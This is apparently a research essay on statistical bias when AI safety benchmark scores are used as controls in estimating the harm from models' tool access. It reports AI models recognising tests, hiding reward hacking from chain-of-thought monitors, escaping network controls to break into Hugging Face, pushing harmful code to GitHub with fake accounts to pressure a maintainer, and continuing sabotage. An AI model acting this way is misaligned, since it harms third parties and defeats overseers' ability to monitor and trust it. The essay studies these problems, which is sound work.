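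The two studies differ in ways that could account for much of the gap. Petrova and Burden used one set of scenarios and one language model as the judge, which would tend to make scores agree. Their models also ranged from weak to very strong, and about half of the variation in the general factor was associated with capability. The OpenAI study mixed evaluations with different formats and graders but covered only one company's models, which probably differ less from each other. The relevant correlation is the one among the models being compared, so a single score is likely to capture more of safety when the models come from many companies than when they are one company's recent releases.

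Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's training data with health conversations that rewarded good behaviour, and the model then did better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The parts of safety evidently respond to some common influence. But the differences between finished models, which a control variable has to account for, can still come mostly from other sources, such as developers working on refusals in one release and on factual accuracy in the next.

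A benchmark's label is not a reliable guide to which aspect of safety it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to test. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks in the same group were often near zero or negative. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model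 that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly.

Scores can agree better within narrower groups of benchmarks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares nine safety benchmarks and finds mostly very low correlations, but scores clearly agreed among three tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Even a single benchmark can mix several traits, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found for HarmBench.

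For tool access, the most relevant benchmarks are those that test agents, but there is little evidence that they agree on which models are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four agent benchmarks covering direct misuse, hidden instructions planted in web pages or emails, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). With four rankings, that is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs, slightly below the zero expected from random rankings. Twelve models are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but an analyst who controlled for one of these scores would have little reason to think that it covered the risks tested by the other three.

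### Risks that benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 of them (81%) test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of anticipated risks, and only two test for entirely unforeseen ones. It argues that this leaves structural blind spots, and that good results may give people unwarranted confidence.

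The objection is more serious for forecasts than for controls. No company can have based its decisions about tool access on a type of failure that nobody had foreseen. Such a failure will cause harm that a forecast misses, but it biases the estimated effect of access only if it is correlated with access for some other reason. Failures that the developer can observe but the benchmark doesn't test are more worrying for a control. The review counts 143 benchmarks (68%) that test a single exchange with the model, whereas developers also see long conversations and multi-step tasks before they decide on access.

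The reviewers also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 grade harm by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels they use. A model that gives a slightly rude answer can therefore receive the same score as one that gives usable instructions for an attack.

### Exposure and severity

A failure rate is only one ingredient of harm. Roughly,

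harm = number of requests × share of requests that are risky × failure rate × damage per failure

On a log scale, these become a sum of four terms, and a safety score gives information about only one of them, the failure rate. The remaining three are part of u, which stands for the other causes of harm, unless the analyst measures them.

To weight failures by how common each kind of request is, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* multiplies failure rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of requests in 314 risk categories, by each category's share of the public WildChat conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the calculation gives:

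| Category | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

(The paper's main text swaps the failure rates and results for violence and sexual content. These figures follow its appendix.)

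The failure rates differ by a factor of nine, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about 1,000. The absolute numbers are probably too high, since benchmark requests are more adversarial than ordinary ones, but the weighting can still change which model looks safer. Averaged over these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 82.9%. Weighted by how common the requests are, the expected failures per million requests are about 20,000 for Claude 3 Opus and 13,700 for Llama 3 8B. Llama's figure is lower because it refused more of the requests for sexual content.

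Whether the weighted score is a better control depends on the outcome. Sexual content makes up 90% of Claude 3 Haiku's expected failures, so the weighted score mostly measures safety on that topic. That is appropriate if the outcome is a count of policy violations. If the outcome is deaths and injuries, the 11 self-harm failures may matter more than all the others, and the weights would have to include severity.

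Severity is harder to estimate than frequency. The same paper estimates the cost of copyright claims for a platform with about 3.6 million requests a year. It multiplies a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of requests that are jailbreaks, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and the average award, to get roughly $10,000 a year. Replacing the average award with an unusually large one raises the figure about 90-fold, which is more than any plausible improvement in measuring the failure rate would change it.

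The number of users can also outweigh safety. In a test of replies to teenagers who had injured themselves in a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below an acceptable standard 12.5% of the time. Using surveys and assumed usage, not observed harm, the reviewers estimated that the OpenAI model's burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large, because far more teenagers use it. On the log scale, a 14-fold difference is 2.6, which is more than a standard deviation of safety contributes in the running example. Per conversation, however, the estimated burden was about 1.5 times as large for Claude Sonnet 5, whose replies fell further short on average. The equal failure rates don't show this difference.

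An analyst can account for the number of users by measuring harm per conversation. The damage per failure needs more care because tool access can increase it. A mistaken answer about a bank transfer does no harm until the model can make the transfer. That extra damage is part of the effect of access, so adjusting for it would remove some of what the analyst wants to estimate. But if companies where failures do more damage also give their models more tools, as in the earlier payments example, even a complete safety score would not correct for that.

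## Scores that change for reasons other than safety

A noisy score still removes some of the bias, so long as its errors are unrelated to tool access. But if testers run every model with whatever tools its developer provides, a model with a web browser can look up a company named in the test, find that it doesn't exist, work out that the situation is staged and behave better. Of two equally safe models, the one with the browser then scores higher. This is differential error, meaning error that depends on the regressor (here, tool access) even among equally safe models. Controlling for a score with this kind of error can leave more bias than omitting the score.

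### The bias from a shifted score

Let each unit of access add δ to a model's score without changing its safety:

z = s + δ·x + e

The noise e is unrelated to everything else, as before, and λ is the reliability that the score would have without the shift. If δ were zero, the best straight-line prediction of safety from access and the score would be

s = a·x + b·z + r

where, with the variances of access and safety both equal to 1,

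a = ρ(1 − λ)/(1 − λρ²)

b = λ(1 − ρ²)/(1 − λρ²)

The weight a is what access still reveals about safety at a given score. It equals ρ times the surviving share of the bias from the earlier formula. When δ is not zero, subtracting δ·x from the score gives back the unshifted score, so the prediction becomes

s = a·x + b·(z − δ·x) + r = (a − bδ)·x + b·z + r

Substituting this into the harm equation gives a coefficient of β1 + γ(a − bδ) on access. The bias is therefore

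γ(a − bδ)

In the running example with λ = 0.8, a is 0.125 and b is 0.75. A shift of δ = 0.5 gives a bias of −2 × (0.125 − 0.375) = 0.5, so the estimated effect of access is 1.5 when the true effect is 1. The table also includes a case with no confounding (ρ = 0).

| Shift in the score per unit of access (δ) | Estimate if ρ = 0.5 | Estimate if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No score in the regression | 0 | 1 |
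| −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.17 | 1 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.6 |

The estimate rises with δ because the regression compares models with equal scores. If wide access inflates scores, a model with wide access is on average less safe than a model with the same score and narrower access, and the regression wrongly counts the extra harm as an effect of access.

A small positive shift helps. At δ = a/b, or about 0.17, the inflation exactly offsets the confounding that noise in the score leaves behind, so the score meets the proxy condition by accident. Above δ = (ρ + a)/b, or about 0.83, the estimate is further from the truth than it would be without the score. A smaller negative shift is enough to do harm. At δ = −ρ, the score is uncorrelated with access, so adding it doesn't change the estimate. Below −ρ, adding it increases the bias.

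In the last column there was no confounding to remove, so all of the bias comes from the control.

A more reliable score can increase the bias, because the regression gives that score more weight and therefore also gives more weight to the shift in it. As λ approaches 1, the bias approaches −γδ. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.86 when λ = 0.5, 1.5 when λ = 0.8 and 2 when the score has no noise (λ = 1).

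These shifts are in standard deviations of safety. On the invented 400-item benchmark described earlier, models' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, so δ = 0.83 is a shift of only 4.2 points per unit of access.

Differential error also biases the estimate when the score is the outcome, although ordinary noise would not. Regressing the score on access gives a slope of ρ + δ, so if both are 0.5, the safety advantage of models with more access would look twice as large as it is.

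A source of error that adds the same amount to every model's score changes only the constant in the regression. If the error differs between models but is unrelated to access, it is noise, which lowers λ. It adds to δ only if it differs with access among equally safe models, and that depends on the source of the error and on the regressor.

### Scores that depend on who built the model

Developers publish many safety scores themselves. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and note that organisations use different protocols, judges and numbers of attempts, which makes their models hard to compare. If companies with lenient protocols also give their models more tools, δ is positive.

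Using a single tester avoids most of this problem, but a score may still mean different things for different companies' models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* looks for such differences in HarmBench. It uses results from HELM Safety, which gives the same items to all 81 models in the study. The 398 items are 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. A model passed an item only if both of the language models acting as judges gave its answer full marks.

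The researchers first tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results. They fitted item response models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The best model with one ability gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of about 72% (log-loss 0.322). A model with three abilities, one each for direct, embedded and copyright requests, gave them about 77% (log-loss 0.258). Seven abilities, one for each topic of harm, did hardly any better than three. The ability to refuse direct requests correlated at 0.785 with the ability to refuse embedded ones, but at only 0.451 with the ability to refuse copyright requests. The researchers suggest that whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but by less.

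They then matched OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 on overall refusal ability and looked for items that one company's models still passed more often. They found 13, using a cutoff that would have only a 5% chance of flagging any item if the companies did not differ. When they scored the three kinds of item separately and matched models on each score, only one item remained. A second statistical method found 17 items when models were matched on overall ability and 2 when they were matched on the separate scores.

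This pattern would arise if the two companies' models had different strengths. If one company's models are better at declining copyright requests, for example, their overall score overstates how well they refuse help with violent crime. An analyst who uses that score to study violent crime then introduces an error that depends on the developer. The researchers do not conclude that this is the whole explanation. The separate scores come from the same items being tested, so matching models on those scores can hide real differences between the companies. Models from one company also share training methods, which may have inflated the original 13.

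The 13 items have little effect on the total score. Even if every one of them favoured the same company by 50 percentage points, its total would rise by only 1.6 points. But this kind of test cannot detect an advantage that is the same on every item. If one company's models recognised every HarmBench prompt and refused more readily for that reason, they would look more able, and no item would stand out. The audit therefore does not put an upper limit on δ.

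Developer-related error would affect the estimate for any regressor that varies between companies, such as tool access, price, human review of a model's actions, or whether the model is open for anyone to download. The audit flagged no items when comparing open and closed models, although closed models averaged 0.776 on the benchmark and open ones 0.507. Closed models may really refuse more, so the gap in averages alone is not evidence of differential error.

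An analyst with several models from each company can give every company its own constant in the regression. This compares each model only with others from the same company, which removes any error that all of a company's models share, but it also makes the score less reliable. If half of the variance in safety is between companies, a score with λ = 0.8 overall has a reliability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 within a company. At ρ = 0.5, adjusting for the score would then leave 40% of the bias instead of 25%.

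### Exposure to test items

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much this helps by deliberately exposing models to test answers. Each of 2,048 new tasks was a database query or a short Python program that depended on one missing value. The model had to pick the value from four options, and nothing in the task revealed which was right, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model on the answers to opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task, one version had seen the answer and the other had not.

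Exposure to the tasks raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and task type. Gemma 4 31B gained 10.7 percentage points on database queries and 4.3 on Python, while Mistral 7B gained 3.2 and 7.2. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains, which then ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. Renaming all the tables and data fields still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points, so benchmark designers can't fully undo a leak by rephrasing the questions.

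These results weaken the reply that leaks affect every model. Both models had the same amount of exposure, yet Gemma gained about three times as much as Mistral on one type of task, and Mistral gained more on the other.

The size of these gains is a poor guide to how much exposure would raise safety benchmark scores. Singh repeated each informative training record 32 times, far more exposure than a stray copy on the web would provide, and the model could answer correctly only from memory. On a safety benchmark, the right answer is often a refusal, which a model can also give to an unfamiliar request. Exposure might teach the model to refuse only those prompts and close variants, or it might make the model more cautious in general, in which case part of the higher score would be real.

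Exposure to test questions also seems to differ between existing models. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model pass 100 multiple-choice questions to another copy, either as completely as possible or through several copies that each deleted part of a question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material. The damaged questions should have been harder, but many models did better on them under some settings, by amounts that varied between models. Song and colleagues think the fragments reactivated memories of the test, and conclude that similar scores can deserve very different levels of confidence. This evidence is indirect, because several rewordings of a question might help a model for other reasons. With 100 questions, a gain of a few points could also easily be chance.

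Release date is the regressor most likely to be correlated with exposure to the test, because only models trained after a benchmark's publication can have learned from the published items. Tool access is also at risk of this if newer models get more tools. Suppose exposure adds 6.3 points, the average in Singh's experiment, and each extra unit of access goes with a 25-percentage-point rise in the share of models that have seen the test. Exposure then raises the average score by 1.6 points per unit of access. With a true spread of 5 points, δ is about 0.32, and the estimated effect of access moves from 0.75 to about 1.2, which is nearly as wrong in the other direction.

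### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could shift scores without any leak. In part of the study that produced the production-rate forecasts, Carroll measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. One copy of GPT-5.2 responded to real users, replayed conversations and a range of traditional tests, which included public and private tests of both safety and ability. A separate copy read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. In every category of traditional test, the second copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were mostly given away by crude signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations mistaken for tests, users were trying out the model or asking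 for help with schoolwork.

Being able to spot a test when asked is not the same as thinking about it during the test. Carroll's team therefore also searched the written reasoning that models produce before they answer:

| What appeared | Tests of alignment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how it was being overseen | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

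The rates for replayed conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, so this problem should affect a score based on replay less.

The experiment covers only one model, so it can't be used to estimate δ. If every model in a comparison recognised nearly every test and responded in the same way, there would be no differential error. That is more plausible for a set of leading models than for a set that also includes weak ones. Suppose weak models recognise half the items, strong models recognise nearly all of them, and recognising an item adds 10 percentage points to the chance of passing it. Strong models then gain 5 points more than weak ones. If they also have one more unit of access, δ is 1 for the 400-item benchmark, and the estimated effect of access is 2.25. Evaluation awareness is therefore most likely to distort estimates for regressors that rise with a model's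 ability, as tool access probably does.

Even if every model recognized the test, their scores might not all shift equally. Recognizing a test can't improve the score of a model that would never misbehave, but it can greatly improve the score of an unsafe one. If recognition halved every model's failures, it would also halve the true differences between their scores. With the same amount of noise, a reliability of 0.8 would fall to 0.5, and the share of the bias that remains would rise from 25% to 57%.

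A score may also understate a model's safety, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack systems it would leave alone in real use. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests because of a misconfiguration, although the models' instructions had described the setting as a simulation without internet access.

### Differences between model generations

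A related incident shows how hard it can be to separate safety from awareness. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that during a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real project on GitHub, a platform for sharing software, and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute urged caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it had designed the test.

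If a newer model attacked less in the same test, it might be safer, better at detecting tests, or both. Testers could try to separate these explanations by telling the model that its target was a real person, but the model might still classify the situation as a test.

UK AISI also tested whether Claude models would continue attempts at sabotage. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. The institute warns that models' increasing awareness of being evaluated limits what these results can show. The models differ by only a few percentage points, so a modest difference in awareness could account for the gaps.

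When a score is the outcome, models' growing awareness of being tested would make each generation look safer than it is. When the score is a control, the same error would make newness look more harmful than it is. A new model would be less safe than an old one with the same score, and the regression would attribute the additional harm to the model's newness, or to its tools if access had grown at the same time. Comparing models within a single generation avoids this, since they would share much of the shift. Fitting a separate constant for each generation also works when each has enough models.

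### Training against the measured sign

Developers can change a score most directly by penalising the sign that testers look for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, as well as by not taking it.

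Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking (getting a high mark without properly doing the task) became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

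A monitor that counts only the shortcuts a model mentions would have missed the deterioration. The model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the total grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. The monitor would have shown an improvement of about 10%, and one that searched for hacking-related words would have shown a larger improvement.

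The regressor most at risk here is the training method. Someone comparing methods by how often models admit to shortcuts would have preferred the run with the penalty on reasoning. If every developer made the same mistake to the same degree, the error would be the same for all models, but the two Google runs show that it can differ even within one company. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that later models could inherit some of the concealment if developers use these models to start their training. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading the reasoning.

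Scores that depend only on what a model does are less exposed to this problem, although a developer can train against behavioral signs too. The problem also affects evidence on evaluation awareness. A model that has learned not to mention shortcuts may also have learned not to mention noticing a test, so a low rate of remarks about being tested is weak evidence that the model did not notice.

### Scores measured too late

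A perfectly accurate score can still be the wrong control if testers measure it after the regressor has changed the model's safety. Suppose a developer that plans to offer wide tool access first trains the model to complete long tasks without giving up, and that this training makes it less willing to stop when a task turns harmful. Let s0 be safety before the training and let each unit of access change it by κ:

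s = s0 + κ·x

The full effect of access on harm is then β1 + γκ, which includes the harm that the tools make possible and the harm from the less safe model. With κ = −0.25 and the other values from the running example, it is 1 + (−2)(−0.25) = 1.5. The correlation between access and the original safety is now ρ, which stays at 0.5.

| Control | Estimate with a perfect score | Estimate with λ = 0.8 |
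|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score from before the training | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Score from after the training | 1 | 0.88 |

Adjusting for the late score removes the confounding, but it also removes the part of the effect that runs through safety. The late score equals s0 + κ·x + e, so it measures the original safety with a shift of δ = κ. The bias relative to the full effect is therefore γ(a − bκ), the same formula as for differential error, even though the late score correctly measures how safe the model has become.

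The schooling example has the same problem if people take the IQ test after leaving school. If schooling raises IQ scores, then holding the score fixed removes part of schooling's effect on wages from the estimate. But the score also reflects the ability people had before schooling, so leaving it out would leave the estimate confounded by that ability.

The right estimate depends on the decision. A company that connects a payment account to a finished model, without retraining it, needs the effect of access at a given level of safety, which is 1. A regulator deciding whether to allow products with wide access would want 1.5, because companies retrain models as part of building those products.

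A score from before the model's release is not enough to measure the full effect if the developer decided on wide access early and trained the model for it, because even the first public score would come after that training. The analyst would need a test of a version from before the training, which probably only the developer could provide.

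## When release decisions are based on the score

Most of the bias described so far arises because access to tools is related to aspects of a model's safety that the score misses. If the people who grant access know nothing about the model except its score, no such relation can arise, and controlling for the score can remove all of the confounding even if the benchmark measures safety poorly.

### Potential outcomes

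Economists often describe this case in terms of potential outcomes. Suppose for now that x is 1 for a model with a web browser and 0 for a model without one. Each model then has two potential harms, y1 with a browser and y0 without, and the effect of the browser on that model is y1 − y0. An analyst can observe only one of the two, so they have to use the models without a browser to estimate how much harm the models with one would have done without it. This works only if the two groups have the same average y0, which they don't if developers give browsers to safer models.

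In this framework, de Luna and colleagues define two types of proxy variable. A Type I proxy meets two conditions. In the notation of the running example, with ⊥ for "is independent of" and the bar for "among models with the same", they are

y0 ⊥ (x, z) | s, and likewise for y1

x ⊥ s | z

The first condition is a stronger form of redundancy. Among equally safe models, neither the score nor whether a model has a browser gives any information about how much harm the model would do with a browser or without one. The second is the proxy condition, which now requires full independence instead of applying only to linear predictions. The score must also predate the decision about the browser, and at every score, some models must have a browser and others must not.

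The proof combines the two conditions:

1. At a given score, having a browser tells nothing about safety. This is the proxy condition.
2. Among models that share both a score and a level of safety, having a browser tells nothing about y0. This follows from the first condition.
3. So at a given score, having a browser tells nothing about safety and y0 taken together. A general rule of conditional independence allows this step.
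4. In particular, at a given score, having a browser tells nothing about y0.

The last line no longer contains safety, only the browser, the score and harm. Among models that score 80%, for example, the average harm from those without a browser equals the average harm that those with one would have caused without it. The same argument for y1 covers the reverse comparison. The analyst takes the difference in average harm between models with and without a browser at each score, then averages it over all the scores.

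This argument does not require linear relationships. If a payment account adds a lot of harm to an unsafe model and hardly any to a safe one, the comparison at each score still gives the right average effect, whereas de Luna and colleagues note that a simple linear model would not. An analyst who only wants to know the browser's effect on the models that have one can also drop the conditions on y1.

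### The caseworker's prediction

Their example of a Type I proxy is a programme for unemployed people. A caseworker interviews each person, records some characteristics, and predicts how long the person would stay unemployed without the programme. The prediction draws on things the caseworker doesn't record, such as how motivated the person seemed. If the caseworker then assigns places using only the prediction, the recorded characteristics and some unrelated variation, researchers can adjust for the prediction and recover the programme's effect.

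The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. If the caseworker overestimates how long someone will be out of work, the error also affects who gets a place, so adjusting for the prediction accounts for it. The adjustment is not enough if the caseworker acts on an impression that the prediction leaves out. De Luna and colleagues concede that this may be hard to rule out in practice and suggest that researchers check how sensitive their results are to it.

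### Access granted from the score alone

The same reasoning applies to tools. Let x again stand for the amount of access, and suppose developers set it by

x = a·z + w

where w is unrelated to safety, to the error in the score and to the other causes of harm. This is the earlier equation for access with no weight on private knowledge, so access is unrelated to r, the part of safety that the score misses. The proxy condition therefore holds whatever the reliability of the score, and the regression gives the true effect of 1.

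The result changes when a developer acts on its own knowledge of the model. The table compares three ways of deciding on access. The correlation between access and safety is 0.5 in all three, so the regression without a score always gives 0. In the middle row, developers give equal weight to the score and to what they know about safety from other sources.

| How developers decide on access | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
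|---|---|---|---|
| From the score only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From the score and their own knowledge | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| From their own knowledge only | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

In the bottom row, the score is an ordinary indicator, and the estimates follow the formula for measurement error. In the top row, a model that scored too high by chance also got more tools than its safety merited. But the regression compares it with other models that have the same score, and chance raised their scores by the same amount on average. If the score were pure noise, the decision would be random, and there would be no confounding to remove.

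To produce a correlation of 0.5 between access and safety, a score with λ = 0.8 has to account for 31% of the variation in access, while a score with λ = 0.3 has to account for 83%. The estimate depends on the variation in access that the score leaves unexplained, so with the noisier score it would still be correct on average but much less precise.

### How developers use evaluations

Published policies suggest that leading developers are closer to the middle row than the top one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes pre-release tests as measuring "proxies" for whether a model has reached a new level of risk, using performance thresholds that the company set in advance. This resembles a decision based on a score, but OpenAI also considers attacks on the model by human experts, outside advice and third-party evaluations, and calls its conclusion "a holistic judgment based on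 the totality of available evidence". Many of the tests also measure what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, more than how it tends to behave. A safety benchmark may therefore be a small part of the evidence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's article on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, and that OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

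Much of the evidence behind a release decision is private. Before employees can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests it partly by replaying past sessions with its coding tool. Employees then use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and their experience informs the release decision. OpenAI also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It reviews the alerts its monitoring system raised during staff use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI publishes evaluation results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. But if two models had identical published results and one had behaved badly during staff use, the company would presumably treat them differently.

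The final decision also involves judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may also ask for further evaluation before a release.

Commercial pressure can sometimes help the analyst. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model. If the timing of a rival's launch is unrelated to the safety of OpenAI's own model, the launch adds to w, the variation the estimate depends on. The launch would bias the estimate if the rush to respond also shortened the model's safety training or left less time to set up monitoring.

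These documents describe one company and concern release and safeguards rather than how many tools a model gets, so they can't show how large the bias would be. But they make it hard to believe that safety affects access only through a published score at a company like OpenAI.

For developers, the reviewers' own verdict would be a better candidate for a Type I proxy. If the Safety Advisory Group wrote down a numerical forecast of harm before each decision, and the leaders decided from that forecast alone, the forecast would play the same role as the caseworker's prediction. It would not matter how much private knowledge went into it. OpenAI already documents a justification for accepting a model's risks, so adding a forecast would be a modest change. Outside analysts would also need to see the forecast, and giving them access is probably harder.

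### Strict thresholds

A decision can also depend too closely on the score. Suppose a developer gives a browser only to models that pass at least 67% of the items on the invented 400-item benchmark, and to all of them. The proxy condition holds, but models with the same score either all have a browser or all lack one, so the analyst can't compare models with and without a browser at the same score. This is why de Luna and colleagues include unrelated variation in the assignment rule for the job programme. Without it, everyone with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics would get the same treatment.

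A regression would still produce an estimate by extending the line fitted to models without a browser into the range where every model has one. That estimate would rely on the relationship staying linear there.

Comparing models just above and just below the 67% threshold is more reliable, and economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A model that passed 66.5% of the items and one that passed 67.5% probably differ mostly by luck, but only the second has a browser. Scores on that benchmark average 67% with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so about 14 of every 100 models would score within a point of the threshold. If the threshold were 75%, only about five would.

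Even among these models, those just above the threshold score about one point higher on average than those just below. With a reliability of 0.82, this implies that they are about 0.16 standard deviations safer, which lowers their log harm by 0.33. If a browser raises log harm by 1, a plain comparison of the two groups would give an estimate of 0.67. Fitting a separate line to the scores on each side of the threshold removes this bias, but it needs more models than are available.

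The estimate also applies only near the threshold, so it would be little help in judging the danger of giving a browser to a model that passes 40% of the items. The design fails if developers retest models that narrowly miss and keep the best result, because the models just above the threshold would then include those whose developers tried hardest to get them over it.

Real thresholds are less strict than this. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Judgements like this can put two models with the same score on different sides of a threshold, which gives the analyst something to compare. But if the reviewers separated the models because they knew more about one of them, the comparison is confounded. The analyst needs cases where models with the same score were treated differently for a reason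 unrelated to safety, such as a delayed product launch.

### Models that never reach users

If a model fails its tests and the developer withholds it, nobody learns how much harm it would have done. This missing data does not bias the estimate for released models if release depends only on the score, because removing all the low scorers leaves comparisons among high scorers unchanged. But the estimate covers only models that passed, so a regulator would have to extrapolate to predict what would happen under a lower pass mark.

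Selective release does cause bias if the standard depends on developers' private knowledge and is stricter for models with wider access to tools. Suppose λ = 0.8 and developers release every model with narrow access. Wide access is one unit higher, and they release models with wide access only if they are safer than the average model with the same score. Even if access was unrelated to safety at each score before these decisions, released models with wide access are now safer on average than those with narrow access and the same score. The remainder r has a standard deviation of 0.45, so if it is normally distributed, its better half averages 0.36. Log harm is therefore 0.71 lower for the released models with wide access than it would be without selection, and the estimated effect of access is 0.29 instead of 1.

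A model can also do harm without being released. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A data set of harm from released products would leave out this incident, which is direct evidence of what an unreleased model can do.

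### When the score itself affects harm

Redundancy fails, as in the earlier example of staff review, if people trust a high scorer more or check its actions less often. Let each unit of score add η to log harm in this way:

y = β1·x + γ·s + η·z + u

Replacing s with θ1·z + r, as in the original derivation, gives

y = β1·x + (γθ1 + η)·z + (γ·r + u)

The direct effect of the score on harm changes the coefficient on the score but not the coefficient on access, because the score is already in the regression and its coefficient absorbs the effect. With λ = 0.8 and the score in the same units as safety, θ1 is 0.8 and the coefficient on the score would normally be −1.6. If lighter monitoring adds 0.5 to harm per unit of score, that coefficient becomes −1.1. An analyst would then underestimate how much harm goes with low safety, but would still get β1 right if access depended only on the score. If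 developers relied on their own knowledge instead, the estimate of β1 would be 0.75 with or without the direct effect.

Safeguards that developers add after a bad result have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that met the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity capability and therefore needed stronger safeguards for release. If developers responded to a low safety score in the same way, the extra safeguards would reduce the harm done by low-scoring models, and the coefficient on the score would again move towards zero.

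But the linear model only accounts for an effect that changes linearly with the score. Suppose developers give browsers only to models that score above a threshold, and customers stop reviewing models' actions above the same threshold. Harm could then jump at the threshold for both reasons. Neither a regression nor a comparison of models near the threshold could separate the browser's effect from that of the missing review.

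A hidden cause that affects both the score and harm is a more general threat. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company with a large compliance team might both coach its models for the benchmark, which raises their scores without making them safer, and monitor live traffic closely, which reduces harm. A company that supplies banks might coach its models because its customers ask for scores, but each failure might do more harm because the models handle money.

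Call this hidden cause q, and let z = s + q. If q is unrelated to safety and has a variance of 0.25, the score has a reliability of 0.8.

| Effect of q on log harm, per unit | Estimate if access depends on developers' own knowledge | Estimate if access depends only on the score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
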